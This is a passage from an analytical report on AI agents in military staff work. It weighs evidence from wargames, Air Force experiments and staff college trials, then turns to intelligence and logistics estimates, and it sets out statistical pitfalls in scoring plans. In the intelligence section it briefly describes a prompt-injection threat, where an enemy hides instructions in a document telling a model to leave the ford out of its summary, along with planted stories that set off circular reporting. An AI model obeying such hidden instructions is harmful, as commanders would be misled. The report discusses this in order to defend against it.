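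IFPV therefore includes a tougher simulated opponent. Huang and colleagues trained a small language model on simulated battles to predict where the attacking aircraft would go and direct the defences accordingly. Against this opponent, IFPV's plans succeeded in 61 percent of runs, compared with 49 percent for plans from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the next best planner. IFPV's advantage in losses disappeared, with an average of 0.84 aircraft lost under its plans and 0.75 under Gemini's.

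How good a plan looks can depend heavily on the opponent it is tested against. In the easier of two scenarios, plans from another model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, succeeded in about 7 percent of runs against the simple opponent and 4 percent against the trained one, but in 67 percent when GLM-5, a general-purpose language model, played the enemy. A staff that asked its usual chat model to play the enemy might have thought those plans were good.

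Reading a plan is also a weak check. A language model, human experts and the simulator each ranked seven of IFPV's plans. The experts and the simulator disagreed only about which of the top two was better. The language model put a plan in fourth place that both the experts and the simulator ranked sixth. The plan read well but sent the aircraft into the defenders' line of fire.

IFPV combines the simulation results into one score:

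score = λ₁ × success rate − λ₂ × cost − λ₃ × deviation from the planned route

Cost covers both lost aircraft and ammunition. The λs work like the weights in a staff's decision matrix, so whoever sets λ₂ decides how many aircraft a success is worth. In a headquarters the commander should make that choice, but it could easily be left to a programmer by accident. The simulator is also much simpler than a brigade's defence of a river. It shows a flat map, stops after 20 simulated seconds and does not let the attackers change their plan.

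A plan also needs testing against more than one enemy reply. Park and colleagues would play the options against the enemy's most likely plan, but staffs normally consider the most dangerous one as well. In *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026) fixed a plan for Blue, the friendly side, in each of 50 invented scenarios. Blue won 92 percent of the simplified battles when Red, the enemy, had one randomly generated reply, and 82 percent when Red generated eight replies and used the best.

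Their software scores each plan's quality, *q*, as 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk. Blue's advantage is then (*q* for Blue − *q* for Red + 2) ÷ 4, so 0.5 means the two plans are equally good. The advantage fell from 0.516 with one Red reply to 0.485 with eight and 0.479 with sixteen. Blue's plans had gone from slightly better than Red's to slightly worse, but Blue still won most of the battles, presumably because it had more combat power. A staff that looked only at the win rate could miss that its plan had become weaker than Red's.

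Vidra and colleagues also tried a council of five software planners, with critics that challenged each proposal and an adjudicator that had the best two revised. The council's advantage was 0.509, but its win rate was 82 percent, no higher than before. None of these tests used a language model. The planners chose their actions largely at random, so the results are better evidence about how to test plans than about how well agents write them.

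The researchers also found a fault in their own software. One setting was supposed to change how a scenario was framed, but the program stored the setting and never used it, so a test of whether framing affected the plans showed an effect of exactly zero. A headquarters could easily have taken that result as proof that loaded wording did not affect its planner.

### Feedback and the written order

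COA-GPT used each comment to revise the plan under review. When a user of the Brazilian retrieval system rates an answer badly and explains why, the software instead adds the explanation to its future prompts as a rule. It can hold up to 15 rules. In testing, a reviewer asked for numbered lists and the system began to produce them. That rule was harmless, but an officer might write "treat the ford as impassable" after a week of rain, and the rule could still affect plans once the ford is passable again. Someone on the staff has to be responsible for the list and delete outdated rules.

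The last step is to turn the chosen course of action into an operation order. Hans, Ustun and colleagues worked on this with the Command and General Staff College in *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025), using a fictional corps attack the college had written for its students. A coordinating agent asks helper agents about each unit's purpose, its expected position and the events that would change the plan. It considers each answer before asking the next question, and it can go back if something doesn't fit.

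The researchers had the most trouble with maps. When the researchers described the terrain in words, the models confused directions and failed to connect the terrain with unit movement. Full map images contained too much detail. The models did better when a helper drew a simplified map showing only the units, obstacles and routes relevant to the question.

Hans and colleagues also sorted the parts of a training scenario by how much human work each needs. In their scheme, people should make the creative and subjective choices, with the model suggesting options. A model can predict where units will be over time, but a person should verify the result. Hans and colleagues classed the paragraph on movement and manoeuvre as fully automatic because it mostly restates information from earlier steps.

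A published side-by-side comparison of the agent's version of that paragraph with a human expert's suggests that the agent's version needs checking after all. The expert makes the 25th Infantry Division the main effort, sends it across a river under attack and ties later moves to numbered decision points. The agent's paragraph has the division advancing and helping to secure the same objectives, but it never mentions the river crossing or the decision points. It also states that friendly forces "will decisively defeat" an enemy unit, which is a hope and not an instruction. The prose is fluent and sounds military, but a brigade that received it would not know to bring bridging equipment forward. Leaving out the river is a serious omission, though this is a single example from an older model, GPT-4o.

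### A wargame at the staff college

The Command and General Staff College used an agent to adjudicate another staff wargame. The officers moved their forces, and the agent decided what happened. An instructor and two student officers described the exercise in Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making*. The college has also tried the software on mission analysis, according to the journal.

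The officers chose a model similar to GPT-4.1 with a context window of one million tokens, about eight times the size of the November agent's. They gave it doctrinal manuals, the operation order and handbooks on friendly and enemy capabilities. They converted most of these into "ontology objects", meaning text that software has extracted and sorted into a regular structure. The agent's instructions were to act as an impartial adjudicator and analyst.

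The staff then played two courses of action, with each turn made up of an action, a reaction and a counteraction. For the first course, the officers wrote detailed prompts that listed every friendly action in every field, from intelligence to supply. The results consistently favoured friendly forces, and officers had to step in to keep the game realistic. For the second course, they ran two agents side by side. One received a similarly detailed prompt, and the other only the main effort and key tasks. The officers found the second agent's results far more realistic.

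They concluded that too much detail had constrained the agent's reasoning. A simpler possible explanation is that a prompt that describes friendly actions at length and enemy actions briefly, if at all, may lead a model to write a story in which the friendly actions work. Either way, if the short prompt leaves out how each course handles fuel or engineers, the agent can't distinguish a course that handles them well from one that handles them badly, and finding such differences is a large part of the purpose of a staff wargame.

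The November exercise complicates the lesson because its organisers credited strict formats with reducing the "Blue bias" of earlier versions, yet officers still had to correct optimistic loss estimates and make enemy missiles more lethal. A useful next test would separately vary whether the format is fixed and how long the list of friendly actions is.

In the third turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to fix, or pin in place, a defending enemy force of more than five companies. The agent put the battalion at 75 percent of its combat power after the fight and the enemy at 40 percent. The officers thought this was too optimistic and asked for the reasoning. The agent cited the effects of air support and artillery, which it had treated as fully available, in line with the doctrinal tables in its files. The officers realised they had assumed that this support would make only a marginal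 difference, and they reran the turn with weaker support.

| Air support | Artillery | Friendly combat power after the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% |
| Effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The reruns showed that the officers had assumed, without saying so, that aircraft would be available, and that this assumption was worth 20 points of the battalion's strength. They could now ask whether bad weather, enemy air defences or another unit's emergency might make the aircraft unavailable. The commander could then decide whether to attack without guaranteed air support. The agent's odd number prompted this discussion, though a human umpire could have done the same.

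The test showed that weaker support led to heavier losses, which is sensible, but this does not justify the officers' claim that it "proved that the AI's initial logic was sound". An agent that overstated friendly strength by 15 points every time would have produced the same pattern, and this staff had already seen its detailed prompts produce results that favoured friendly forces. The account also gives only one result for each combination. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so the five-point gap between losing the aircraft and losing the artillery could be chance. Repeating each run ten times would have shown how much the results varied.

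The agent's explanation is weak evidence too, because a model can write a plausible account of a number after producing it some other way. An officer could check the arithmetic by working out the 75 percent by hand from the doctrinal tables. Testing whether the tables describe real fighting is harder. The college could start with the Army's combat training centres, where instruments record who hit whom in large exercises. It could give the agent the opening positions from past exercises and compare its predicted losses with the recorded ones.

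## How good are machine-made plans compared with those of officers?

Software can draft plans far faster than officers, but the evidence that its plans are as good is much weaker. In the result most favourable to software, the Air Force judged 97 percent of one program's options workable, compared with 48 percent of those from human crews. The crews were working on unfamiliar problems, and the program may not have been a language model. In a trial at the US Army's staff college, two students with agents finished a mission analysis in less than half the time that fourteen students needed, but their brief had no maps and no risk assessment.

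### DASH-2

In 2025 the Air Force ran three short experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. DASH-2 covered one narrow task, choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. Henley reported for the Air Force in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that six companies and one Air Force team watched crews do this unaided, then had two weeks to build software to help the crews.

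Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said that the crews took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The crews therefore took 320 seconds per plan and the software 0.8, which is the 400-fold difference given in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The wait for a full set of options fell by a smaller factor of 120.

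Neither ratio includes the time needed to check the software's plans. Officers usually consider whether a plan will work as they write it, so the crews' 16 minutes presumably include some checking. A crew that has to read all ten machine plans saves time only if it spends less than 95 seconds on each. Two of the companies, however, each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. No crew could read that many, so software would have to choose the few that people see.

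Some of the machine plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude described one that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Anyone who hadn't seen the forecast would think such a plan was sound. Claude gave no failure rate. Henley reported that the software was about as accurate as the crews, which is compatible with Claude's account because the crews made mistakes too. Henley also estimated that in one case a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90.

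### DASH-3

The third experiment, in autumn 2025, used broader problems. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to plan an airstrike, move aircraft away from a damaged base, investigate a strange electronic signal and protect a drifting Navy ship. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports that the crews and the software received the same background material of about 20 pages, including the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance.

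In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that the crews typically took about 19 minutes to produce options, 48 percent of which were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options met that standard.

The comparison is uneven because it sets the best of several tools against typical crews. If seven equally good tools each had a 70 percent chance of solving any given problem, and each tried 20 problems, luck alone would raise the best score to about 83 percent on average. Luck on that scale can't explain a 49-point lead, so the winning tool probably did beat the typical crew on these problems. But a headquarters would also want to know how the average tool did and how the winner compared with the best crew. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives those scores.

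Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, gave Breaking Defense several other reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately put the crews under stress and taken them outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews were also using unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. A headquarters could prepare missile data in advance, but it could translate a new order only after receiving it, which would use up planning time.

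The Air Force ran the programme and also judged the plans. The published accounts don't give the criteria for a viable plan or state whether the judges knew which plans came from software. The percentages also count options rather than problems, so a program that produced a hundred slight variations on one sound defence of the river could score 100 percent and still give the commander only one idea. Two officers who proposed a sound plan and a bolder one that failed would score 50 percent.

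It is also unclear whether the winning tool was a language model. The Air Force did not identify the companies. Ohlund mentioned language models when he discussed hallucination, so some of the tools may have used them. But he also described software that weighed fuel, time limits, routes and groups of aircraft, and ordinary optimisation software handles such problems well by searching combinations under fixed rules. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, which is reassuring about language models only if a language model chose the plans.

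The fault Claude described in DASH-2 involved weather, which the DASH-3 simulation did not fully include. Organisers entered airfield closures and delays by hand. The 97 percent figure therefore doesn't show that the developers had fixed the fault.

DASH-3 is fair evidence that well-prepared software can keep track of many numerical limits that tired people forget, but much weaker evidence about planning as a whole. The Air Force counts generating courses of action as one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. A plan that the judges consider viable can therefore still need further work from a crew.

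### A mission analysis by two students

The trial at the Command and General Staff College used language models, and its task was much closer to ordinary staff work. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes how fourteen students did the mission analysis for a training scenario in the usual way, with little help from software. Two students built agents on a Palantir platform and produced a rival brief.

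The staff of fourteen took about five hours, though the published breakdown of their time adds up to 5.5. The pair took two hours, one to set up the agents and one to generate the products. That is about 70 person-hours against four. The saving may have been smaller, since the staff's time included a rehearsal and the pair's apparently didn't. However, a staff that kept the agents could skip much of the set-up next time.

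The pair used four agents:

- The first read the order, the doctrine and the commander's guidance, and listed tasks, facts, assumptions, shortages and risks.
- The second read the main order, the intelligence annex and intelligence doctrine, and described the enemy and the ground.
- The third combined their work into a timeline, a problem statement, a mission statement and criteria for comparing courses of action.
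- The fourth made the slides and saw only what the other three had written. If they had all missed a task in the order, it had no means of finding it.

The agents' brief scored 60 percent, where 100 percent meant an exact match with the human staff's products. Without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, it scored 90 percent. The intelligence section scored 30 percent, because the agents could describe a terrain overlay in words but couldn't draw one.

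The 90 percent figure excludes the visual slides, which made up a large part of the brief. Assuming every slide counted equally, they were a third of the brief if they scored zero, and half if they scored 30 percent, as the intelligence section did. A commander needs those slides to see where the enemy's vehicles can go.

More seriously, the scoring treats the students' brief as the right answer. If the agents had noticed that someone must clear civilian traffic off the approach road and all fourteen students had missed it, the agents would have lost points for including a correct task. They would have lost nothing for ignoring the ford if the students had ignored it too. The article rates the agents' problem and mission statements as clearer and more concise than the students', but the scale gives no credit for this because its top score is for an exact match.

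The score also barely reflects how serious an omission is. The agents' brief had no risk assessment, although the first agent was supposed to list risks. According to the article, gaps in the instructions caused this. On a slide-by-slide count, the omission may have lowered the score by only a few points, but the commander has to decide whether to accept the risks and could not do so from this brief.

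An instructor and a student at the college wrote the article and name no outside graders, so they were probably grading their own project. The student has a master's degree in data science, which is rare on a battalion staff. They ran the trial only once, and another group of fourteen might have finished in four hours or written a better mission statement. The trial is good evidence that two capable people can quickly produce a usable text draft, but it can't show how that draft compares with the work of a good staff.

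Reports from other users also suggest that agents are useful for mission analysis. Students at the Marine Corps' staff college were more likely to use a language model for this step than for later ones, according to War on the Rocks. An account from the Modern War Institute describes an operations officer who arrived at the mission analysis brief with a working draft instead of a folder of marked-up notes. People still had to check the essential tasks, the assumptions and the risks. Neither report measures whether the finished analysis was better.

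### The 36 percent claim

Scale AI, which holds the Thunderforge contract, advertises that agents can cut planning time by 36 percent in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page for an e-book. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the claim as a finding from independent tests of mission analysis, in which quality matched or exceeded that of control groups.

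A trial with control groups could be better evidence than anything from the staff college. But neither page states which organisation ran the tests, how many teams took part or who judged the quality. Without those details the figure is an advertising claim, and a headquarters shouldn't base its schedule on it. *Agentic Warfare*, Scale AI's own policy brief, says that trials of AI in wargaming have produced too little comparative evidence, and recommends that the Pentagon compare staffs with and without agents in every major wargame that uses AI.

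### Tests that found faults

In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (2025, Dakota State University research collection), Schroder, Raskin and colleagues adapted Palantir's AI platform to write courses of action for a battalion. They further trained a model on manuals and other military documents, then tested it on tactical scenarios written by senior military professionals. The model produced effective plans for some scenarios, but it also misread data, gave inconsistent outputs and handled graphics poorly.

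Because language models' outputs are inconsistent, one good plan is weak evidence that a model plans well. A single result in the staff college's wargame was likewise weak evidence. Human staffs vary too, but an officer can at least ask a human planner what changed.

The Army War College tested Donovan, Scale AI's planning assistant, in a week-long classified wargame in May 2025 with staff from US Army North, the Army headquarters under Northern Command. In *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) report that Donovan guessed at movement times and other figures instead of calculating them, couldn't reason about geography, and did not reliably retain earlier exchanges. Wilcox also co-wrote the college's original report on the test. The observations come from people who run wargames professionally, but Wilcox and Pfaff don't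 score Donovan's plans against a staff's.

An agent that guesses a movement time can seriously mislead a commander. Suppose 121 vehicles drive 48 kilometres at 24 kilometres an hour, with 100 metres between them. The first vehicle arrives after two hours, but the column is 12 kilometres long, so the last arrives half an hour later. A model that predicts a plausible answer may well give two hours, and a commander who believes it will expect a complete defence when a fifth of the total movement time still remains. Ordinary software could do the calculation, but the agent would have to use it and include the length of the column.

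The vendor did not fix these faults after the wargame. According to Wilcox and Pfaff, the programme that paid for Donovan could buy licences but could not fund further development. The weakness in geography also matches the experience of a brigade in the 101st Airborne Division. Its commander told Breaking Defense that the brigade kept language models out of course of action development because they don't really understand three-dimensional space (*Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, 2026).

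### What newer models change

Many of these results come from models that are now old. The staff college's mission analysis agents ran on a model equivalent to GPT-4.1, and Wilcox and Metcalf report that Donovan was running on GPT-4o in July 2025. Newer models with better tools can avoid some of the faults, particularly those in arithmetic, memory and producing files.

*Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes a later test at the staff college, in which a student group with no intelligence officer used a commercial version of Claude instead. The task was to decide which of five plans the enemy was following as 40 scripted reports came in. The students wrote detailed instructions for each staff product, covering the doctrine to follow, the questions to ask first and the layout of a spreadsheet for tracking the evidence. Claude kept running notes, assessed each report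 as it arrived and produced the spreadsheet.

By the end of the exercise, Claude estimated the likelihood of one enemy plan at 60 to 65 percent and another at 30 to 35 percent. The students thought the enemy's bridging equipment was stronger evidence for the second plan than Claude did. They sensibly let Claude keep its own weighting so that they had a contrary view to argue with. But Noll and McConnell don't say which plan turned out to be right, and no group did the same exercise without Claude.

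The newer model kept track of 40 reports and filled in a spreadsheet, and the remaining disagreement was about what a piece of evidence meant. The older failures are poor evidence of what current models can't do, but newer models still need proper comparisons. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans failed about half the time against IFPV's tougher opponent. A staff that buys a current model can't assume that anyone has shown it to plan well.

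### Scoring a plan without an answer key

Plans are hard to compare partly because people can agree on every fact and still rank them differently. In the river example, the choice between courses A and B depended on how the commander weighted the criteria. Judges who haven't been given those weights will use their own. Asking only whether a plan is viable, as the Air Force did, avoids this problem, but both courses would probably pass, so the test wouldn't show which was better.

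Fighting the battle doesn't show which plan is better either, because a good plan can lose. Suppose one plan would win 60 percent of the time and another 50 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, testers would need nearly 400 battles with each plan, more than any training centre could put a brigade through.

In *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), Scale AI favours testing plans in physics-based simulators, where planning agents would try hundreds of thousands of variations and pick out the best. This would catch many plans in which forces run out of fuel or arrive too late.

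When agents choose the top plan from so many, its score tends to overstate how good it is. Suppose agents test 1,000 plans, all with a true 60 percent chance of success, and simulate each one 50 times. By luck alone, the top plan will appear to succeed about 82 percent of the time. Simulating that plan again with new random events would correct this overestimate, but not one caused by a mistake in the simulator, such as letting tanks cross soft ground too easily. A search through thousands of plans is likely to find the ones that benefit from such a mistake.

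Comparing machines with people can hide a fault that they share. Wilcox and Metcalf describe an exercise in July 2025 in which Army strategists wrote policy proposals after an imagined Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor Donovan, a language model system, mentioned Taiwan, and the lead instructor noticed the gap. Wilcox and Metcalf see this as proof that language models can't think of something for which they have no precedent. But the students missed it too, so the case is weak evidence that the fault is peculiar to machines. It is better evidence of a problem with scoring, because a grader who used the students' papers as the answer key would have found nothing wrong with the machine's omission.

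Testers can build an answer key for parts of a plan. They could hide ten inferred tasks in an order, along with a false load limit for the bridge and two conflicting supply figures. They could then give the order to several staffs, some with agents and some without, and count how many of these items each staff found. Experienced officers who didn't know which staffs had used agents could judge the finished plans against weights set by the commander. The count would be objective, but it would cover only the problems the testers had thought of. The officers would also judge the rest of the plan, though they could still disagree about whether to defend the river by holding the bank or by counterattacking.

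## What do agents do in intelligence and logistics work?

To judge a plan to defend the river, a staff needs to know whether enemy tanks can use the ford and whether its own reserve has the fuel to counterattack. Agents now help intelligence officers with the first question and logistics officers with the second. In intelligence, they mostly sort, translate, summarise and draft, and the main danger is that a summary leaves out doubts stated in the original report. In logistics, they mostly fetch figures and pass them to other software, and one wrong figure can make an impossible plan look feasible. Armed forces and their suppliers have published many claims about time saved, but almost no measurements of whether commanders made better decisions.

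### From reports to an assessment

Intelligence work begins with the commander's questions. Suppose the brigade commander asks whether the enemy will use the ford. Over the next day, the intelligence section receives drone video, intercepted calls, patrol reports and local news. An agent can sort, translate and summarise this material, then draft an answer. It can also list what is still unknown and suggest ways to find out, such as sending an engineer to measure the water's depth. An officer then decides whether the answer is good enough for the commander and whether the measurement is worth the risk to the engineer.

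Sorting is especially hard to check because officers don't see the reports the agent leaves out. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive in a day and ten of them matter. The agent flags nine of the ten, plus 50 useless ones. The officers read 59 reports instead of 1,000, but the tenth important one is among the 941 the agent didn't flag. If they also read 100 of those at random, they have about an 11 percent chance of finding it. If the agent misses one important report every day, ten days of such checks give them about a two-in-three chance of catching at least one. Random checks can therefore show that the agent is missing important reports, but they usually won't find a particular one in time.

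Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described the report as the work of AI alone, though a person presumably chose the question. Ellis also announced AI "coworkers" that would flag trends, draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's standards. He said the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts," but key judgments are the conclusions of that thinking, and an analyst who starts from an AI draft sees a conclusion before doing the analysis.

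Research on the quality of such drafts is limited. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, criticises papers that treat a drafted report as if it were verified intelligence. In one evaluation it covers, models could produce structured drafts while sorting and searching, but none wrote acceptable reports on harder questions, such as who was behind a complex cyberattack. The survey found no paper that measured whether AI-assisted intelligence led to better decisions.

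### Likelihood, confidence and sources

American intelligence agencies share a set of standards for analysis, which grew out of a law that drew on the findings of the commissions on the 11 September attacks and on weapons of mass destruction (McMahon, 2024). The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gives each term for likelihood a range: "unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent, "roughly even chance" 45 to 55, "likely" 55 to 80 and "very likely" 80 to 95. Confidence is separate and depends on how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst could judge that the enemy will likely use the ford but have low confidence because the only evidence is one villager's account.

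Under the standards, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, in case readers confuse them. This helps readers of the full assessment, but it makes the caveat easy to lose in a summary. An agent told to shorten the page may keep "the enemy will likely use the ford" and cut the next sentence, about the villager. When another agent condenses that summary for the morning briefing, "will likely use" can become "plans to use".

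Summaries drop conditions in the same way. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the river will fall by Thursday and, if it does, a 70 percent chance that the enemy will attack across the ford. If the ford is unusable at high water, the chance of an attack there is 49 percent, or roughly even. A summary that leaves out the river level describes the attack as "likely".

A staff can preserve the likelihood, the confidence level and any conditions by storing them in separate fields, which ordinary software copies into every summary. An analyst still has to fill in the fields. A model will supply a confidence level if asked, but its "moderate confidence" may reflect only the usual wording of such documents.

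ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* requires analysts to add an endnote wherever a judgment depends on a source. They should cite the most original source that has the information in usable form. They also describe each source's credibility, including its age, its possible motives and any risk of deception. Agents that rely on retrieval can easily fail to cite the most original source, because they tend to cite whichever document the search found, which may be a summary. The requirements apply only to certain products that agencies send outside their own organisation. In urgent military operations, full sourcing may arrive after the fight at the river is over, because analysts may leave it out if they add it within 30 days.

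### Circular reporting and planted stories

In circular reporting, one claim arrives by several routes and so looks confirmed. Suppose a villager tells a patrol that tanks can cross a ford. The patrol's battalion reports this, an agent at division includes it in a summary, and an allied headquarters repeats it in its own. When the brigade's agent searches for evidence about the ford, it finds matching documents from three headquarters, all based on what the villager said.

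The effect on the estimate can be large. Suppose the staff starts with a one-in-five chance that tanks can cross the ford, or odds of 1 to 4, and thinks the villager is three times as likely to say they can if that is true as if it is false. One report then raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43 percent, which is still "unlikely" on the ODNI scale. An agent that treats the three documents as independent, when all of them come from one conversation, triples the odds three times, to 27 to 4. That is 87 percent, or "very likely", and the commander might well move troops to the ford as a result.

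Secrecy makes the loop harder to see. When analysts prepare a less secret version of a product for wider release, they may have to alter or remove source details, so two versions of the same story can show no sign of a common origin. Such copies may soon become more common. In October 2026 the Pentagon ordered a small trial of AI for deciding how secret information is (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, said that automation could help information reach allies who need it, but that classification mistakes could also happen faster.

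An enemy can start the loop on purpose by paying the villager or posting a fake video of a tank in the river. *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a warning from General Randall Reed, the head of US Transportation Command, that adversaries could manipulate algorithms and cause "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". But a planted video can mislead officers even if the model doesn't hallucinate, because an officer who checks an accurate summary against the video will find nothing wrong. An enemy can also hide instructions in a document, for example telling any model that processes it to leave the ford out of its summary. Officers may never see that text, so they depend on technical safeguards to stop it.

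ICS 206-01, a US standard from December 2024, was the first to set out how analysts should cite AI, although it covers only public and commercial information. According to Pangea Research, analysts must treat an AI tool as a source and give enough detail for readers to judge its output. If a data provider did not create the information, the citation should also identify who did and what changed on the way. Federal News Network reports that, under the standard, agencies are to limit sharing open-source material that nobody has evaluated. Tracing a claim to its origin is the right remedy for circular reporting. However, treating the model as a source carries a small risk, because a reader who sees it listed beside the report it summarised could count one source as two.

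Good records would also help. The U.S. Army memo *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025) requires the owners of AI systems to capture prompts and outputs as potential records. A staff that suspected a loop could follow those records back towards the villager, if every headquarters involved had kept them and was willing to share them.

Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University argues in the CIA's journal that existing rules are inadequate because they don't explain how to validate a machine's judgment or audit its influence (*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, 2026). Pfaff wants analysts to mark what AI contributed and describe the prompts, and wants agencies to require formal dissent and to review cases in which AI led to mistakes. On analytic bias, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* refers to the general standards, which apply no matter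 who drafted a page but were designed for analysts who could explain how they reached a conclusion. Pfaff also recommends using several models so that analysts don't all converge on one answer. That wouldn't help much at the ford, where every model would have the same three documents and someone would have to ask where each headquarters got its information.

### From stock reports to a supply estimate

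Logistics officers forecast what each unit will use, compare it with what the unit has, and plan deliveries to cover the difference. The commander gets an estimate of whether the brigade can supply each course of action and where it might run short.

Much of the work is collecting figures. A Marine planner who wants to know whether a deployed unit has what it needs must query several databases, compare supply and maintenance records and build a spreadsheet, according to Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026). The Marines are testing a "logistics decision engine" that they hope will make this simpler. The figures may also be poor. The U.S. Army's *Automating Reporting for Better AI* notes that soldiers still measure the fuel in a tanker with a wooden stick and report their own maintenance hours, and recommends cheap sensors instead. The Army's sustainment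 manual calls for units to anticipate shortages, and Colonel Tyler Olsen argues for real-time data in *NGC2 at the Tactical Edge* (2026), contrasting decisions based on it with those based on late reports.

A language model may guess at a figure instead of calculating it, as the Army War College found with Donovan. The Modern War Institute reports that section chiefs in a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division caught machine-made time and distance calculations that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that models used in logistics would need links to other tools. A well-designed agent therefore turns an officer's question into a database query, sends the results to a calculator and writes up the answer. To decide which trucks should carry what, it can call an optimiser, software that searches for the best combination within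 fixed limits.

The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies US forces, has emphasized deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input (Nextgov, *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency's end-to-end operations, CIO says*, 2025). It had more than 55 models in production, testing or use for jobs such as predicting demand. Its chief information officer said in February that "not every problem is an AI problem" (Mahoney, *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality*, 2026).

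### A fuel estimate for course B

Even with a calculator, the agent may choose which figures to enter. Course B at the river holds four companies back to counterattack. Suppose they have 56 armoured vehicles, which must wait 12 hours with their engines running and then drive and fight for four hours. The brigade can give them 20,000 gallons, including the fuel already on board. The agent finds a table in which a waiting vehicle burns 10 gallons an hour, but the table is for a lighter vehicle and the correct figure is 15. All these numbers are invented.

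| | Agent's figure | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel burned per waiting vehicle, per hour | 10 gallons | 15 gallons |
| 56 vehicles waiting 12 hours | 6,720 | 10,080 |
| 56 vehicles moving 4 hours at 50 gallons an hour | 11,200 | 11,200 |
| Total needed | 17,920 | 21,280 |
| Available | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Left over | 2,080 | −1,280 |

Using the agent's figure, the staff would report that course B is feasible, but the vehicles would actually have 9,920 gallons left when they started to move. That would last about three and a half hours, so the counterattack would stop nearly half an hour early, perhaps with the enemy still on the near bank.

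The calculator can't detect this mistake, because its arithmetic is right in both columns. But it can work out how wrong a figure would have to be to change the answer. Course B fails if a waiting vehicle burns more than about 13 gallons an hour, and an officer who knows that can ask a mechanic. The fuel stock figure needs the same check. Even at 10 gallons an hour, course B would fail if the brigade had 11 percent less fuel than it reported, and misreading a wooden dipstick could cause an error that large.

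Course B may still be possible with the correct figure. If the crews switch off their engines for four of the 12 hours, the fuel they need falls back to 17,920 gallons, but the reserve might then be slow to start if the enemy came early. The commander has to decide whether to accept that risk, and can do so only if the staff has noticed the shortage.

### Maintenance, movement and contracts

In October 2026 the Army was piloting AIAM, a maintenance tool. *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that soldiers can ask it for repair references, check parts stocks, contact civilian specialists and record faults for a supervisor to vet. Nicholaus Saacks, an Army official, said the aim was to give soldiers more time for "warfighting" (Federal News Network, *This AI tool could transform Army maintenance*, 2026).

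How much a tool like this helps depends on what keeps vehicles out of action. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025), which compares requirements written by experts and by language models, includes a standard measure:

availability = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + repair time + logistics delay)

Suppose a vehicle averages 200 hours of running between failures, 40 hours of waiting for parts and 10 hours of repair. It is available 80 percent of the time. Halving the repair time raises that to 82 percent, while halving the wait raises it to 87 percent. With these figures, a tool that helps find parts sooner would improve availability more than one that speeds up repairs by finding the right page of the manual.

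In the same study, an expert writing a logistics requirement for an unmanned ground vehicle asked for availability above 80 percent, with a goal of 95 percent. The language model's version required at least 336 hours without resupply. That requirement is precise, but a vehicle could run for two weeks without resupply and still spend months under repair.

Movement tables set out which unit uses which road and when. If 20 columns share one bridge, 190 pairs of columns could get in each other's way, and scheduling software can check every pair. The fastest schedule may also be the easiest for an enemy to predict. Reed wants AI to help replace "vulnerable, predictable routing" with randomised deliveries. If one road takes two hours and two others take three, choosing at random raises the average trip to two hours and 40 minutes. Someone has to decide whether the extra safety is worth the added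 40 minutes before the optimiser can produce a sensible schedule.

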